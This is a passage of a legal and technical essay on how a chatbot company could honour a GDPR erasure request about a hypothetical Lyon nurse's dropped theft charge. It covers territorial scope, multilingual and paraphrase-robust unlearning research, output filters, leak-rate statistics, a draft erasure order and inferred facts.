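The argument for removal starts from what Article 17 normally requires. If a customer in Lyon validly asks a shop to erase her account, the shop has to erase it from its servers in Virginia as well as those in France, and nobody regards this as French interference in Virginia. The GDPR covers processing in the context of a company's EU establishment "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not", so the location of the servers matters much less than it can in copyright claims, which can depend on where training took place, as in Getty's London case. *Google v CNIL* limited the display of links and did not concern deletion of stored data, because nobody asked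 Google to delete its index. On this argument, a company whose weights contain Markova's data has to erase the data wherever it keeps the weights, and the effect on users in Texas is incidental.

Defenders of filters can answer that people use a chatbot to find things out, whereas a customer account is private. Deleting the charge from the weights might therefore deprive someone in Texas of information, which deleting the account would not. The CJEU's concern about foreign readers applies to that loss whether one calls the remedy delisting or erasure.

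But the loss is small if the newspaper reports stay online. Even after removing the charge from the weights, the company can set up retrieval to fetch the French reports when a user in Texas asks about Markova and leave them out when a user in Lyon does. The Texan then gets the charge from a named newspaper, with a link, which is better evidence than a sentence from the model's weights. If the reports have disappeared from the web or the chatbot has no search function, removing the charge from the weights does take it away from foreign users.

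When a regulator decides whether to require a change to the weights, it should therefore treat the worldwide effect as a reason against doing so. That reason is weak for Markova, a private person whose dropped charge interests few people outside Lyon and whose case the newspapers still document. It would be much stronger for a minister who wanted a corruption investigation removed, even if a court in the minister's own country had approved the request. CNIL already weighs the harm to the person against the burden on the company before it requires retraining, and it could include the interest of users abroad in the same assessment.

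In France, the company might object that the Conseil d'État has ruled out any remedy with effects beyond the EU. CNIL would have a reasonable answer, because the 2020 ruling concerned an order about what users abroad could see in search results, while an order to leave certain reports out of the next training run concerns what the company stores and processes. CNIL would find it harder to defend an order requiring the chatbot to withhold the charge, whatever its source, from users in Texas, because it demanded almost exactly that of Google.

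### American objections to foreign removal rules

American opposition to foreign removal rules has grown since *Equustek*. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies about foreign laws on online content and encryption, such as the EU's Digital Services Act. He warned that a company that censors Americans to satisfy a foreign government might violate the American ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. He also worried that companies might apply foreign rules to everyone because a single policy is easier to run. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor.

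Neither step was about erasing personal data from a model. But Ferguson's concern about uniform policies applies rather well to a change in shared weights, and it gives companies another reason to prefer a geo-filter, which doesn't change the answers Americans get.

His theory could also create a real conflict of laws, rather than just deprive a company of a choice. Justice Smith kept the *Equustek* order in force because no American law prohibited Google from complying. But if complying with a foreign erasure order were an unfair practice towards American customers, a company might have to break either French or American law.

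So far this is only a regulator's warning, and it would be hard to apply to training data. Developers leave out a great deal of text for quality, safety, copyright and privacy reasons, and a court might well regard these choices as speech protected by the First Amendment. The FTC has also imposed remedies that take effect worldwide. When Everalbum deleted its face recognition models on the FTC's orders, customers outside the United States lost them too.

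### Markova's charge in Lyon, Toronto and Texas

Suppose three hospital recruiters, in Lyon, Toronto and Texas, ask the chatbot about Elena Markova. The weights contain the charge, and the newspaper reports are still online.

| What the company does | Lyon | Toronto | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters answers for users in the EU | No charge | The charge may appear | The charge may appear |
| Filters answers for all users | No charge | No charge | No charge |
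| Removes the charge from the weights and stops retrieving the reports for EU users | No charge | The charge appears only if the chatbot retrieves a report | The charge appears only if the chatbot retrieves a report |

If EU law treats chatbots like search engines, the recruiter in Lyon should not see the charge under any of these arrangements. Recruiters in Berlin and Warsaw should not see it either, unless the public there has a special interest in it, which is hard to imagine.

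The recruiter in Toronto falls outside the EU default. To reach that recruiter, Markova would need the kind of order that Italian authorities can make, which she probably can't get in France. She could also try complaining in Canada, where the company has users, but Canadian courts have not yet decided whether the country's privacy law gives anyone a right to delisting. The *Clearview* decisions help her less than they would help a nurse in Vancouver, because British Columbia's order protected people in that province.

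The same gap exists just outside the EU's border. Geneva is about two hours' drive from Lyon, and its hospitals recruit nurses from France, but Switzerland is not in the EU. A filter that follows the EU's border would hide the charge from a clinic in Lisbon but show it to one in Geneva, where Markova might actually apply. A French nurse looking for work in Geneva would be a good candidate for a case that justified a regulator in going beyond the EU. The Italian complainant similarly had professional interests outside Europe.

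In Texas, the company would have a strong defence if anyone asked an American court to enforce a French order to withhold the charge. It might not be able to use Google's defence, Section 230, because that covers information somebody else provides and a chatbot composes its own sentences. The company would probably have to rely on the First Amendment instead. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not penalise the press for publishing true information from public court records, and the company could make a similar argument for an accurate statement about a charge.

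That defence would protect it only in the United States. France could still fine a company with offices and customers there, and under the GDPR a fine for violating someone's rights can reach 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

The filter that protects Markova until the next training run should cover the whole EU. After that run, the company could keep retrieving the reports for users in Toronto and Texas. A recruiter there could still learn of the charge by searching the web, as anyone using Google could, but the chatbot would no longer reproduce it from its weights.

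## Languages, scripts and spellings of a name

Elena Markova sends her erasure request in French, about a theft charge reported in French newspapers. But a recruiter may ask the chatbot about her in English, and someone who knows her family may type her name in Cyrillic, as Елена Маркова. If the erasure works only in French, both may still learn of the charge.

### Name variants in search

*Google Spain* requires delisting from searches for a person's name, but the court did not define "name". The Article 29 Working Party concluded in its *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014) that the right covers different versions of a name, including family names and different spellings. It also covers pseudonyms and nicknames if the person can show a link to their real identity. The EDPB, which replaced the Working Party, later confirmed that authorities can keep using the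 2014 criteria under the GDPR.

Markova's name has many spellings. A newspaper transcribing it from Russian might print Yelena Markova in English or Jelena Markowa in German. A search operator can handle these variants by keeping a list of names for each delisted link. The language of the page doesn't matter, because the operator removes an address. A Bulgarian translation of a report, published at another address, would need its own request.

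The rule is less clear for searches that combine the name with other words. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, delisting applies, "as a main rule", to searches based on the name. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology trade association, had asked the board to clarify whether that phrase in the draft included such combinations. It added that courts in several member states had refused to extend delisting to them. The final version kept the phrase, and the EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet for search companies, says only that a page may still appear for keywords other than the name.

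If those courts were right, a search for "Elena Markova theft" could still return the reports. That limit would make little sense for a chatbot, because almost every question about her contains words besides her name.

### How a fact crosses from one language to another

A model's weights contain no address to remove, and a fact the model learned from French newspapers can surface in its answer to a question in Russian. Models process text in a series of steps called layers, and research on multilingual models suggests how these make that possible: the early layers take in the words of a particular language, the middle layers represent their meaning in a form that languages partly share, and the last layers turn the result into words again.

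Researchers usually study this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Nobody had written about these authors before, so researchers know what a model has learned about them and in which language.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, in one language at a time. They scored its answers out of 100 for whether the meaning matched the correct answers. After learning the facts in English, the model scored 93 on English questions but only 11 on German ones. When they told it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. Apparently, it had understood the questions but mostly failed to put the answers into German.

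Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, found the same pattern across 174 combinations of language and script in three small models. Learning a fact raised the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 when the question and answer were in the language in which the model had learned it. The gain was 0.47 if only the question was in another language, and 0.09 if the answer was too. Testing a model with Russian questions about Markova and counting only Russian answers could therefore miss a charge that the model would readily state in French.

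Transfer between languages also depends on how much text in each language the model was trained on, how closely the languages are related, and whether they share a script. Script probably matters particularly for names. "Markova" is spelled the same in French and English, but the Cyrillic "Маркова" consists of different tokens, so the model has to learn that the two are the same name.

### Unlearning in one language

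Choi and colleagues showed in 2024 that unlearning in one language may leave a fact available in others. Later experiments measured how much remains. After teaching Qwen the invented facts in one language, Xiang and colleagues made it unlearn them in English or in the language in which it had learned them. These are its scores on questions in the language of learning:

| Language of learning | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in the same language |
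|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90 | 49 | 4 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 4 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 5 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 |

Unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in German or Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet, but little of what it had learned in Russian and nothing measurable of what it had learned in Chinese. If a Bulgarian website had reported Markova's charge, a company that made its model unlearn the charge only in French or English might leave the Bulgarian version largely intact. Russian is a reasonable guide to Bulgarian because the two languages are related and both use the Cyrillic alphabet.

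Unlearning carries over better to other languages if a model learned a fact in only one language and unlearns it in that language. When Qwen learned and then unlearned facts in English, its score fell from 15 to 6 on Russian questions and from 11 to 4 on German ones. If only French texts mentioned the charge, unlearning it in French could remove much of what the model reveals in other languages.

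A fact is harder to remove from a model that learned it in several languages. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught the TOFU facts to Aya-Expanse 8B in ten languages at once, then made it unlearn some of them in one. The forgetting was mostly limited to that language. In one example, the model had learned that an invented Kuwaiti author won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English, it named a made-up prize when asked in English but still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. Unlearning in French removed the correct answer in both languages, but the model then answered the French question by repeating a garbled version of the author's name.

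Farashah and colleagues also found that unlearning can transfer more strongly in one direction between two languages than in the other. With one method, unlearning in English reduced the probability of correct answers in Russian to 38% of its earlier level, while unlearning in Russian reduced the probability in English to 20%. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) found that unlearning in English generally carried over better than unlearning in other languages. The two studies used different models and methods, so a company can't assume that English, or any other language, is the best one to start with.

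Most of the methods that Lizzo and Heck tested failed to produce statistically significant forgetting in any language other than the one used for unlearning. The exception was their own method, which finds and removes the directions in the weights associated with the facts. Unlearning worked better in a given test language when it was done in all the others rather than in just one of them. Newer models also did better than their predecessors, so experiments on small or older models may understate what is possible now.

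Unlearning would also be less orderly for Markova than in these experiments. The researchers had deliberately taught the models each fact and had matching questions in every language. The company might not even know in which languages the model's training data mentioned her charge.

### Less common languages and other scripts

To compare many languages, Skow and colleagues measured how much of a fact was left:

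R = (p_unlearned − p_never) / (p_learned − p_never)

The three p terms are the average probabilities of the correct answer after unlearning, in a model that never learned the fact, and before unlearning. An R of 0 means the model behaves as though it had never learned the fact, and an R of 1 means unlearning has changed nothing.

They stopped each method once it had removed about 95% of this difference in the language of unlearning, then tested the other languages. In each model's worst language, a variant of the NPO method left an average of 49% of the difference. RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations of the unwanted facts, left 75%. Gradient ascent with a retain term left 26%, but on average it pushed the correct answers in other languages below the level of a model that had never seen them. That can reveal that something was erased, because a model that had never learned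 the true answer would not avoid it as strongly.

Most of the languages where unlearning transferred worst were ones with little training text. A model that barely writes a language may be unable to state the fact in it, so speakers of these languages are not always the most exposed. In the Llama model, only 30% of the other languages gave meaningful access to a fact before unlearning, compared with about 65% in the other two models. Russian has plenty of training text, but unlearning transferred worst to it in 27 of the 70 models that Skow and colleagues compared for RMU.

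A model trained to forget a fact in one script can still produce it in another script of the same language. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with answers in the usual Devanagari script. For one question about an author's genre, written in Latin letters, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When the same question was in Devanagari, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

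That experiment changed the script of the whole question, which is a bigger change than spelling one name differently. But Russian speakers often do something similar when they type Russian in Latin letters. A test in Cyrillic would not show whether the chatbot reveals Markova's charge to people who type this way.

### Which languages should the duty cover?

A regulator could limit Markova's erasure to the language of her request, extend it to the EU's 24 official languages, or apply it to every language the model can produce.

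A duty limited to French would protect her from most people who ask about her in Lyon. It would also cost the company the least, since it would need only French examples and tests. But anyone could still get the information by asking in English, including a French recruiter who has noticed that the English answer contains more. When the Article 29 Working Party wrote about delisting on Google's national domains, it wanted a remedy that people could not easily circumvent. Changing the language of a question takes no more effort than changing domains did.

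The language of a request is also a poor guide to what the model has learned. If Markova wrote to the company in Bulgarian, this rule would require it to erase the charge in Bulgarian but not in French, the language of the newspaper reports.

Using the EU's 24 official languages would solve that problem. The list includes English and Bulgarian, so it covers the recruiter and at least some questions that give her name in Cyrillic. It is also easy to check, and it seems to fit the EU-wide scope of delisting. The company would need to translate its examples into languages with relatively little training text, such as Irish and Maltese, and find people to check the results.

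But the scope of delisting depends on where users are, and a user in Lyon can write in any language. Many people in Latvia and Estonia speak Russian at home, and Russian is not an official EU language. "Елена Маркова" is spelled the same in Russian and Bulgarian, so the company could withhold the charge from a Bulgarian speaker and give it to a Russian speaker in the same town. People in the EU who ask in Arabic, Turkish or Ukrainian could also still get it. The official languages are the ones EU institutions work in, so they are a poor guide to which languages people might use to ask about a nurse.

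Covering every language the model speaks comes closest to delisting, which hides a link whatever language the page is in. It would protect Markova best, but it costs most if the company has to carry it out by unlearning. Skow and colleagues tested this on nine models that had learned facts in six languages each. They counted how often the models' answers still disclosed a fact in full and how often the answers were gibberish:

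| Languages used for unlearning | Full disclosure | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% |
| Best three | 20% | 13% |
| All six | 14% | 17% |

Unlearning in all six languages worked much better than unlearning in English alone, but the models still disclosed about one fact in seven. The gibberish appeared in answers about the facts they were supposed to forget. Damage to other facts was about the same with six languages as with one, and slightly lower with the best three. Lizzo and Heck report a different risk, that removing the part of the weights shared between languages harms the model in all of them.

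Three well-chosen languages therefore achieved most of the benefit of six, though the researchers found the best three only by trying the combinations. Skow and colleagues developed a way to predict good combinations from harmless text. Compared with an average combination, those chosen by their method reduced what remained in the other languages by 8% to 27% on invented facts, but by at most about 6% on real news articles, which are closer to Markova's case.

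The regulator could avoid much of this cost by requiring a result in every language and letting the company choose how to achieve it. The company might unlearn the charge in French and two or three other languages, test the rest, and filter whatever remained. If it retrained the model instead, it would have to search the training files for translated reposts and Cyrillic spellings of her name, but it would not need to unlearn the charge in each language.

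A filter has to do more than search for a list of names. Russian names change their endings, so the Russian for "prosecutors charged Elena Markova" contains "Елену Маркову", which a search for "Елена Маркова" would miss. Adding more spellings to the list also catches more people who share the name, especially in Bulgaria and Russia. A filter would work better if it used software to translate a draft answer into French and then checked whether the answer links this particular nurse to the charge. The check would be least reliable in languages that the software translates badly, so some speakers of those languages might still see the charge.

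"Every language the model speaks" also needs a definition, because models can produce a few words of many languages. A model could count as speaking a language if it can state the charge in a way that a reader of that language would understand. This definition would include Russian in Latin letters and exclude languages in which the model produces only nonsense about her. As models improve, more languages would meet the definition, and the company would have to test again.

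## Paraphrases and equivalent wording

A chatbot can repeat the charge against Elena Markova in French without using any of the newspapers' words. If the company stops the chatbot from writing that prosecutors charged her with theft, the chatbot may still write that she was once accused of stealing. Courts have dealt with this problem in cases about social networks, where users repost unlawful content with small changes.

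### Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook

Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek led the Greens in the Austrian parliament. In April 2016 a Facebook user shared a news article about the party's refugee policy, which appeared with her photograph. The user added a comment that insulted her and suggested, without evidence, that she was involved in unlawful conduct. Facebook did not delete the comment when she asked.

That December, a commercial court in Vienna ordered Facebook to stop publishing her photograph with the same allegations, either verbatim or in words of equivalent meaning. Facebook blocked the original post, but only in Austria. An appeal court then narrowed the order so that Facebook had to act on reworded versions only after someone had told it about them.

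The Austrian Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed the broader order. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 shields a company that hosts other people's content from liability if it doesn't know the content is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out. The directive also prohibits member states from making hosts monitor everything they store.

In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national court may order a host to remove identical copies of an unlawful post, whoever uploads them. The order may also cover equivalent content, which conveys essentially the same message but is "worded slightly differently". A defamatory post is illegal because of its message, not its exact wording. If an order covered only the exact words, a user could get around it with a trivial edit, and the victim would have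 to keep going back to court.

The judges set two limits to keep such an order from becoming a general duty to monitor. The order must specify what the host has to look for, such as the person's name, the circumstances of the original infringement and the equivalent content. The differences in wording must also be small enough that the host does not have to "carry out an independent assessment" of the new post. The judges thought the host could rely on automated search tools within those limits.

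They also held that the directive does not prevent an order from applying worldwide, since it sets no territorial limit. Member states must take account of international law when they make such orders. The ruling came nine days after *Google v CNIL* and is consistent with it, because both leave worldwide orders to national law.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Facebook and digital rights activists criticised the ruling, calling equivalent content "a vague concept" that could lead to severe restrictions on expression. The Austrian Supreme Court ruled for Glawischnig-Piesczek in 2020. It treated a post as equivalent if a layperson could see at a glance that its core was the same, or if software could detect this.

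### Künast v Meta

The German politician Renate Künast has spent more than five years trying to obtain a similar order. In a 2010 television discussion, the author Thilo Sarrazin got another guest's surname wrong, and Künast told him that integration starts with him, as a German, remembering the guest's name. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) recounts that someone apparently distorted this sentence, and that a false version has circulated ever since, in which she says that integration starts with him, as a German, learning Turkish.

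Facebook users put the false quotation on a picture of Künast and repeatedly uploaded it with small changes. Meta, which owns Facebook, deleted the copies she reported and left the rest up. She sued in April 2021 to make Meta find the others itself. At a hearing in October 2026, she said that a private individual cannot hire 30 people to search the world for posts with the same meaning.

A Frankfurt court ruled for Künast in 2022, and an appeal court largely upheld the decision in January 2024, though it cancelled her €10,000 in compensation. Meta had to remove content "identical and similar in essence" to the picture, without waiting for her to supply each web address. Meta objects that this instruction is too vague and technically impossible to follow, and that filtering on this scale would remove lawful posts (Etteldorf, 2025, *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks'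 liability for memes*).

Künast's case shows why Meta might worry. The false quotation and the true one begin with the same words, so software that searches for those words will find both. Künast posted a correction on Facebook in 2015, and fact-checkers have published several more. A correction usually has to repeat the false quotation, so a filter could easily remove the correction along with the picture.

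The case is still undecided. On 27 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suspended it and referred questions on six points to the CJEU, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*. One is whether a platform's duty to check similar content is limited to automated means or also includes human review. Meta says it would need human moderators to comply. The 2019 judgment approved orders for equivalent content partly because hosts could use automated tools, so if Meta is right, the Frankfurt order may go too far. But language models have become much better at comparing the meaning of two posts since Künast sued, which weakens Meta's argument.

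### Whether these limits protect a chatbot company

The limits in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* come from a directive that protects hosts, and a chatbot company does not merely host what its chatbot writes. In May 2026, a Munich regional court held a search engine operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content, so the operator could not use the exemptions for hosts and search engines in the Digital Services Act, which has largely replaced the older directive's liability rules.

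Even a host may lose its exemption when the claim is about personal data. In December 2025 the CJEU held that Russmedia, which runs an online marketplace in Romania, was jointly responsible as a controller for a fake advertisement that offered sexual services with a real woman's photographs and phone number. Loschelder's *EuGH* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the hosting exemption therefore does not apply to duties under the GDPR. It notes that Russmedia had reserved extensive rights over its users' advertisements and let people post them anonymously. Künast's case also raises the question of whether the CJEU's reasoning covers Facebook.

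A chatbot company would therefore struggle to argue that the ban on general monitoring protects it from Markova's request. The ban would also make little practical sense for the company, which only has to check answers its own software is about to give, whereas Facebook has to search billions of posts written by other people. The requirement that an order be specific is still worth keeping, because the company needs to know what to suppress, and a vague order would encourage it to suppress too much.

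### Copyright and bare facts

Copyright law draws the line between permitted and prohibited wordings differently. Advocate General Szpunar, who also advised the CJEU in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, proposed a test for chatbot answers in *Like Company v Google*. According to the CJEU, he would find an infringement of the press publisher's right if the chatbot accessed an article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. Otherwise, it depends on whether the answer only relates facts from the article or recognisably reuses its form of expression, so that the user no longer needs to read the original.

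Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful under this test. A summary can follow an article closely enough to replace it. But Szpunar thought the summary in the publisher's own example probably did not follow the article that closely. The article was about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included that fact but added a pool and some critics that the article did not mention.

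An erasure duty has to cover the fact itself, because the fact is what harms the person. An employer who rejects Markova because of the charge does not care whether the chatbot copied its phrasing from a newspaper. Under Szpunar's test, the company could lawfully reduce a 600-word report to the sentence "Prosecutors charged Elena Markova with theft in 2013", even though she wants that statement erased.

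A company therefore can't reuse its copyright safeguards for erasure requests. Software that looks for long passages copied from a newspaper would miss almost every harmful answer about Markova.

### Filters for words and filters for meaning

The cheapest filter looks for particular words. Suppose the company blocks any sentence that contains both "Markova" and "theft":

| Draft answer | Does the filter block it? | Does it reveal the charge? |
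|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors charged Elena Markova with theft in 2013. | Yes | Yes |
| In 2013 Elena Markova faced an accusation of stealing. | No | Yes |
| Elena Markova is a nurse. Prosecutors charged her with theft in 2013. | No | Yes |
| Elena Markova reported the theft of her bicycle. | Yes | No |
| Elena Markova, a dentist, lectures on identity theft. | Yes | No |

The company could add more words to its filter and check whole answers instead of single sentences. That would catch the second and third answers, but it would also wrongly block more answers. The problem is worse in French, where *vol* means both "theft" and "flight", so a filter for "Markova" and *vol* would block an answer about her flight to Madrid.

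A filter for meaning instead uses a second language model to check whether the draft states that this nurse was charged with theft. It should handle all five answers in the table correctly if it has enough information to distinguish the nurse from the dentist. Harder cases include a sentence saying that Markova testified against a colleague charged with theft. That sentence has almost the same words and subject as the forbidden statement, but the accused is the colleague.

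Even a fairly accurate filter can block mostly harmless answers when the statement it looks for is rare. Suppose the chatbot writes 10,000 answers that mention an Elena Markova, and 20 of them would reveal the charge. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 19 revealing answers and about 100 harmless ones, so more than four in five of the blocked answers would be harmless.

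The harm from these mistakes depends on how the company handles a blocked answer. If the software deletes only the suspicious sentence, a user who asks about the dentist loses one line about identity theft. If it refuses to answer, the user learns nothing about the dentist.

### Paraphrases in unlearning tests

Machine unlearning has the same difficulty with wording, since the company has to choose which sentences the model should forget. If it trains the model to stop continuing "In 2013 prosecutors in Lyon charged Elena Markova with", the model may still reveal the charge when asked "Has Markova ever been in trouble with the law?"

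Researchers included rewording in their tests early on. TOFU, a 2024 set of questions about invented authors, measures the probability of a paraphrased correct answer as well as the original one. MUSE, another 2024 benchmark, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books to test separately whether a model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. Most of the methods its developers tried reduced both abilities to some extent but often made the model worse at other things.

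These tests were too easy to pass. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that ordinary changes to the questions, with no attempt to trick the model, significantly affected how successful the unlearning appeared.

They also found the opposite error, in which a test makes unlearning look worse than it is. A small model trained on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors improved on questions about others it had never encountered. It could not have known the facts, so it must have picked up patterns in the questions. In another experiment, they optimised a passage of text to raise a model's score on a biology test. When they placed the passage before each question, the score of a model that had unlearned nothing rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which suggests that the passage itself supplied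 some of the answers.

A multiple-choice question would therefore be a poor test in Markova's case. If a tester asks whether prosecutors charged her with theft, fraud, assault or arson, a model with no information about her will pick theft a quarter of the time by guessing. Open questions worded in many ways give better evidence, for the same reason the Munich court distrusted suggestive prompts.

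The wording of the training data matters as much as the wording of the questions. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on questions and answers together with several paraphrases of each. They then applied unlearning methods to the originals but not the paraphrases. Most methods failed to remove what the model had learned from the originals, because the model had also learned it from the paraphrases. The model could also still answer reworded questions that it had not seen in training.

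A forget set for Markova therefore has to include rewritten versions of the story as well as reposts. Retraining would probably require the same, though the researchers tested it only on image models.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues scored the language model's answers with ROUGE, a family of measures based on shared words, which can miss paraphrases. One version gives the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "prosecutors charged her with theft", the answer "she faced an accusation of stealing" scores 0 even though it reveals the charge, while "prosecutors charged her with nothing" scores 0.8. A company that relied on such a score could report successful unlearning when its model still revealed the information in different words.

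### Sampling many answers

Many unlearning tests take one answer to each question, often the one the model gives by always picking the most probable next word. But chatbot users see less probable answers too. Suppose that after unlearning, the model begins its reply to a question about Markova's past with "I have no information" 98% of the time and mentions the theft charge 2% of the time. One user in fifty will see the charge, but a test that takes only the most probable answer will always miss it.

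Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn made this criticism in a paper on probabilistic evaluation, and proposed estimating the whole range of a model's answers instead. In 2025 Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how likely supposedly forgotten information is to reappear when a model answers the same question several times. They tested on TOFU, MUSE and other benchmarks, and found that leaks persisted across the unlearning methods they compared.

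In their survey of unlearning, Xu and colleagues add that good answers to a limited set of prompts don't prove exact unlearning. They want testers to state how many answers they will sample and to set the threshold for success before they see the results.

Small leak rates add up across users, in the same way as repeated attempts to extract a memorised passage. If each answer has an independent probability p of revealing the charge, the chance of at least one leak in n answers is:

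1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the leak rate p is 1 in 1,000, the probability of at least one leak in a thousand questions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 5,000 questions, it is over 99%. To keep the probability of any leak in a thousand questions to 1%, the company would need a leak rate of about 1 in 100,000.

How much this matters depends on how many people ask. If 30 people a year ask the chatbot about a nurse, a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about a 3% chance that any of them learns of the charge from it. That is much better than a chatbot that tells most of them. If thousands of people ask about a celebrity every day, the same rate would mean several leaks a day.

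The formula also assumes that leaks are spread evenly over all questions, which may not be true. An average of 1 in 1,000 could mean that 999 ways of asking never reveal the charge and one always does. If that one is "Is there anything I should know before hiring Elena Markova?", the average would greatly understate her problem, because employers are the most likely to ask it. A company should report the leak rate for each kind of question as well as the average.

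If people often ask a chatbot about someone, its provider would find it almost impossible to obey an order that prohibited even a single leak about that person. Szpunar's proposal on liability suggests a more workable standard. He would hold a provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. An erasure order could similarly require effective measures and set a maximum leak rate. The provider would then have to correct a rare leak but would not automatically be fined for it.

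### An order for Markova

The Munich ruling on AI overviews is a useful model for drafting an order. LG München I sets out the disputed statements one by one, such as that a company lures customers into subscription traps or often changes its name and web address. Each item describes a message that software could express in many ways. An order for Markova could do the same:

1. **Person.** This order concerns Elena Markova, who worked as a nurse in Lyon in 2013. A confidential annex gives her date of birth, her employers and the known spellings of her name.
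2. **Finding.** The regulator has decided that she is entitled to the erasure of the theft charge that prosecutors in Lyon brought against her in 2013 and later dropped. The annex lists the known reports.
3. **Message.** The company must take effective measures to prevent its chatbot from telling users that prosecutors charged her with this theft.
4. **Equivalent wording.** This includes any answer from which an ordinary reader would understand that the authorities charged, investigated or suspected her in that case. It makes no difference which words the answer uses, or whether it adds that prosecutors dropped the charge.
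5. **Exclusions.** The order does not cover other people called Elena Markova, accounts of the case that do not identify her, or other information about her.
6. **Changed circumstances.** If the company believes that the public now needs to know about the charge, it may ask the regulator to review the order.
7. **Leaks.** The company must keep leaks below the rate that the regulator sets in the annex, and correct any leak it learns of.

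The first four points supply the elements that *Glawischnig-Piesczek* requires: the name, the circumstances and the equivalent content. The company has to interpret its chatbot's answers, but it doesn't have to judge whether the charge is true or whether Markova's privacy outweighs the public's interest, because the regulator has already decided that. Paraphrases are easier to handle in erasure than in defamation, since a small change to an insult can turn it into a lawful opinion, while a reworded charge still reveals the same fact.

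The order itself links Markova's name to the charge, so the regulator should remove her name before publishing it. The annex needs the same protection as the company's filter list.

The fourth point leaves some doubtful cases. "Elena Markova came under investigation over missing property" is clearly covered. "Elena Markova left the hospital in 2013 under difficult circumstances" probably isn't, because it mentions neither a crime nor the authorities. A recruiter might suspect something, but the company would have to judge for itself how much the sentence implies, and the CJEU did not want to leave that kind of assessment to a host.

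## Inferred and invented facts

A recruiter who reads that Elena Markova left a hospital under difficult circumstances has to guess the rest, but a chatbot may supply the missing details. It may infer the theft charge from other facts it still has, or state something no source ever reported, such as a conviction. The company can trace an inferred fact to the facts behind it, but it has no source to delete when the chatbot invents one.

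### Deducing the charge from innocent facts

Suppose the company has removed the charge against Markova from the model's weights, but the model has also learned two other facts:

1. In 2013 prosecutors charged the only night nurse on a Lyon cardiology ward with theft, and later dropped the case. A union newsletter reported this without giving a name.
2. Markova was that ward's only night nurse in 2013. The hospital's staff magazine had praised her for it.

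Together these facts reveal the charge, but deducing it also requires the general rule that if only one person fits a description, the description refers to that person.

To block the deduction, the company must remove one of the two facts or the rule. Removing the second fact would delete part of Markova's work history, which she may want employers to see. Removing the first would delete the event itself, which neither the CJEU nor Canada's Privacy Commissioner has asked a search engine to hide. Removing the rule would do the most damage, because the model needs it to work out whom or what any description refers to.

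*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives a similar example from geology. A model that no longer outputs the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still retain the facts that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. The second fact is general knowledge that nobody would want to erase.

Many deductions about people are only probable. If four nurses had shared the night shift, each would have a one-in-four chance of being the accused, based on the newsletter. A chatbot that named Markova would be right only by luck, and naming a colleague instead would be a false accusation.

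### Whether the law covers an inference

In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see an internal document in which a case officer recorded their details and analysed how the law applied to them. The CJEU held that details such as name, nationality and religion were personal data, but that the legal analysis in itself was not. An applicant can check a date of birth and have it corrected, but not a legal analysis.

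Under EU law, an assessment of a person can be that person's personal data. In the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his marked script. The judges held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. The term includes "opinions and assessments" if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The comments met this test because they evaluated Nowak's performance and could affect his career.

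A chatbot's conclusion that prosecutors charged Markova is much more like the examiner's comments. It is about her, she can lose a job over it, and she can say whether it is true. The rule about descriptions is not about her, so she has no right to have it erased.

The two innocent facts are harder to classify. In *OT* (2022), the CJEU considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an authority published declarations of interests online, including the name of each declarant's spouse or partner. Because readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name, the court held that publishing such names counted as processing sensitive data. In 2024 the court took a similar approach to online orders for pharmacy-only medicines, even though the customer may be buying them for somebody else. An inference can therefore matter legally even if it is uncertain.

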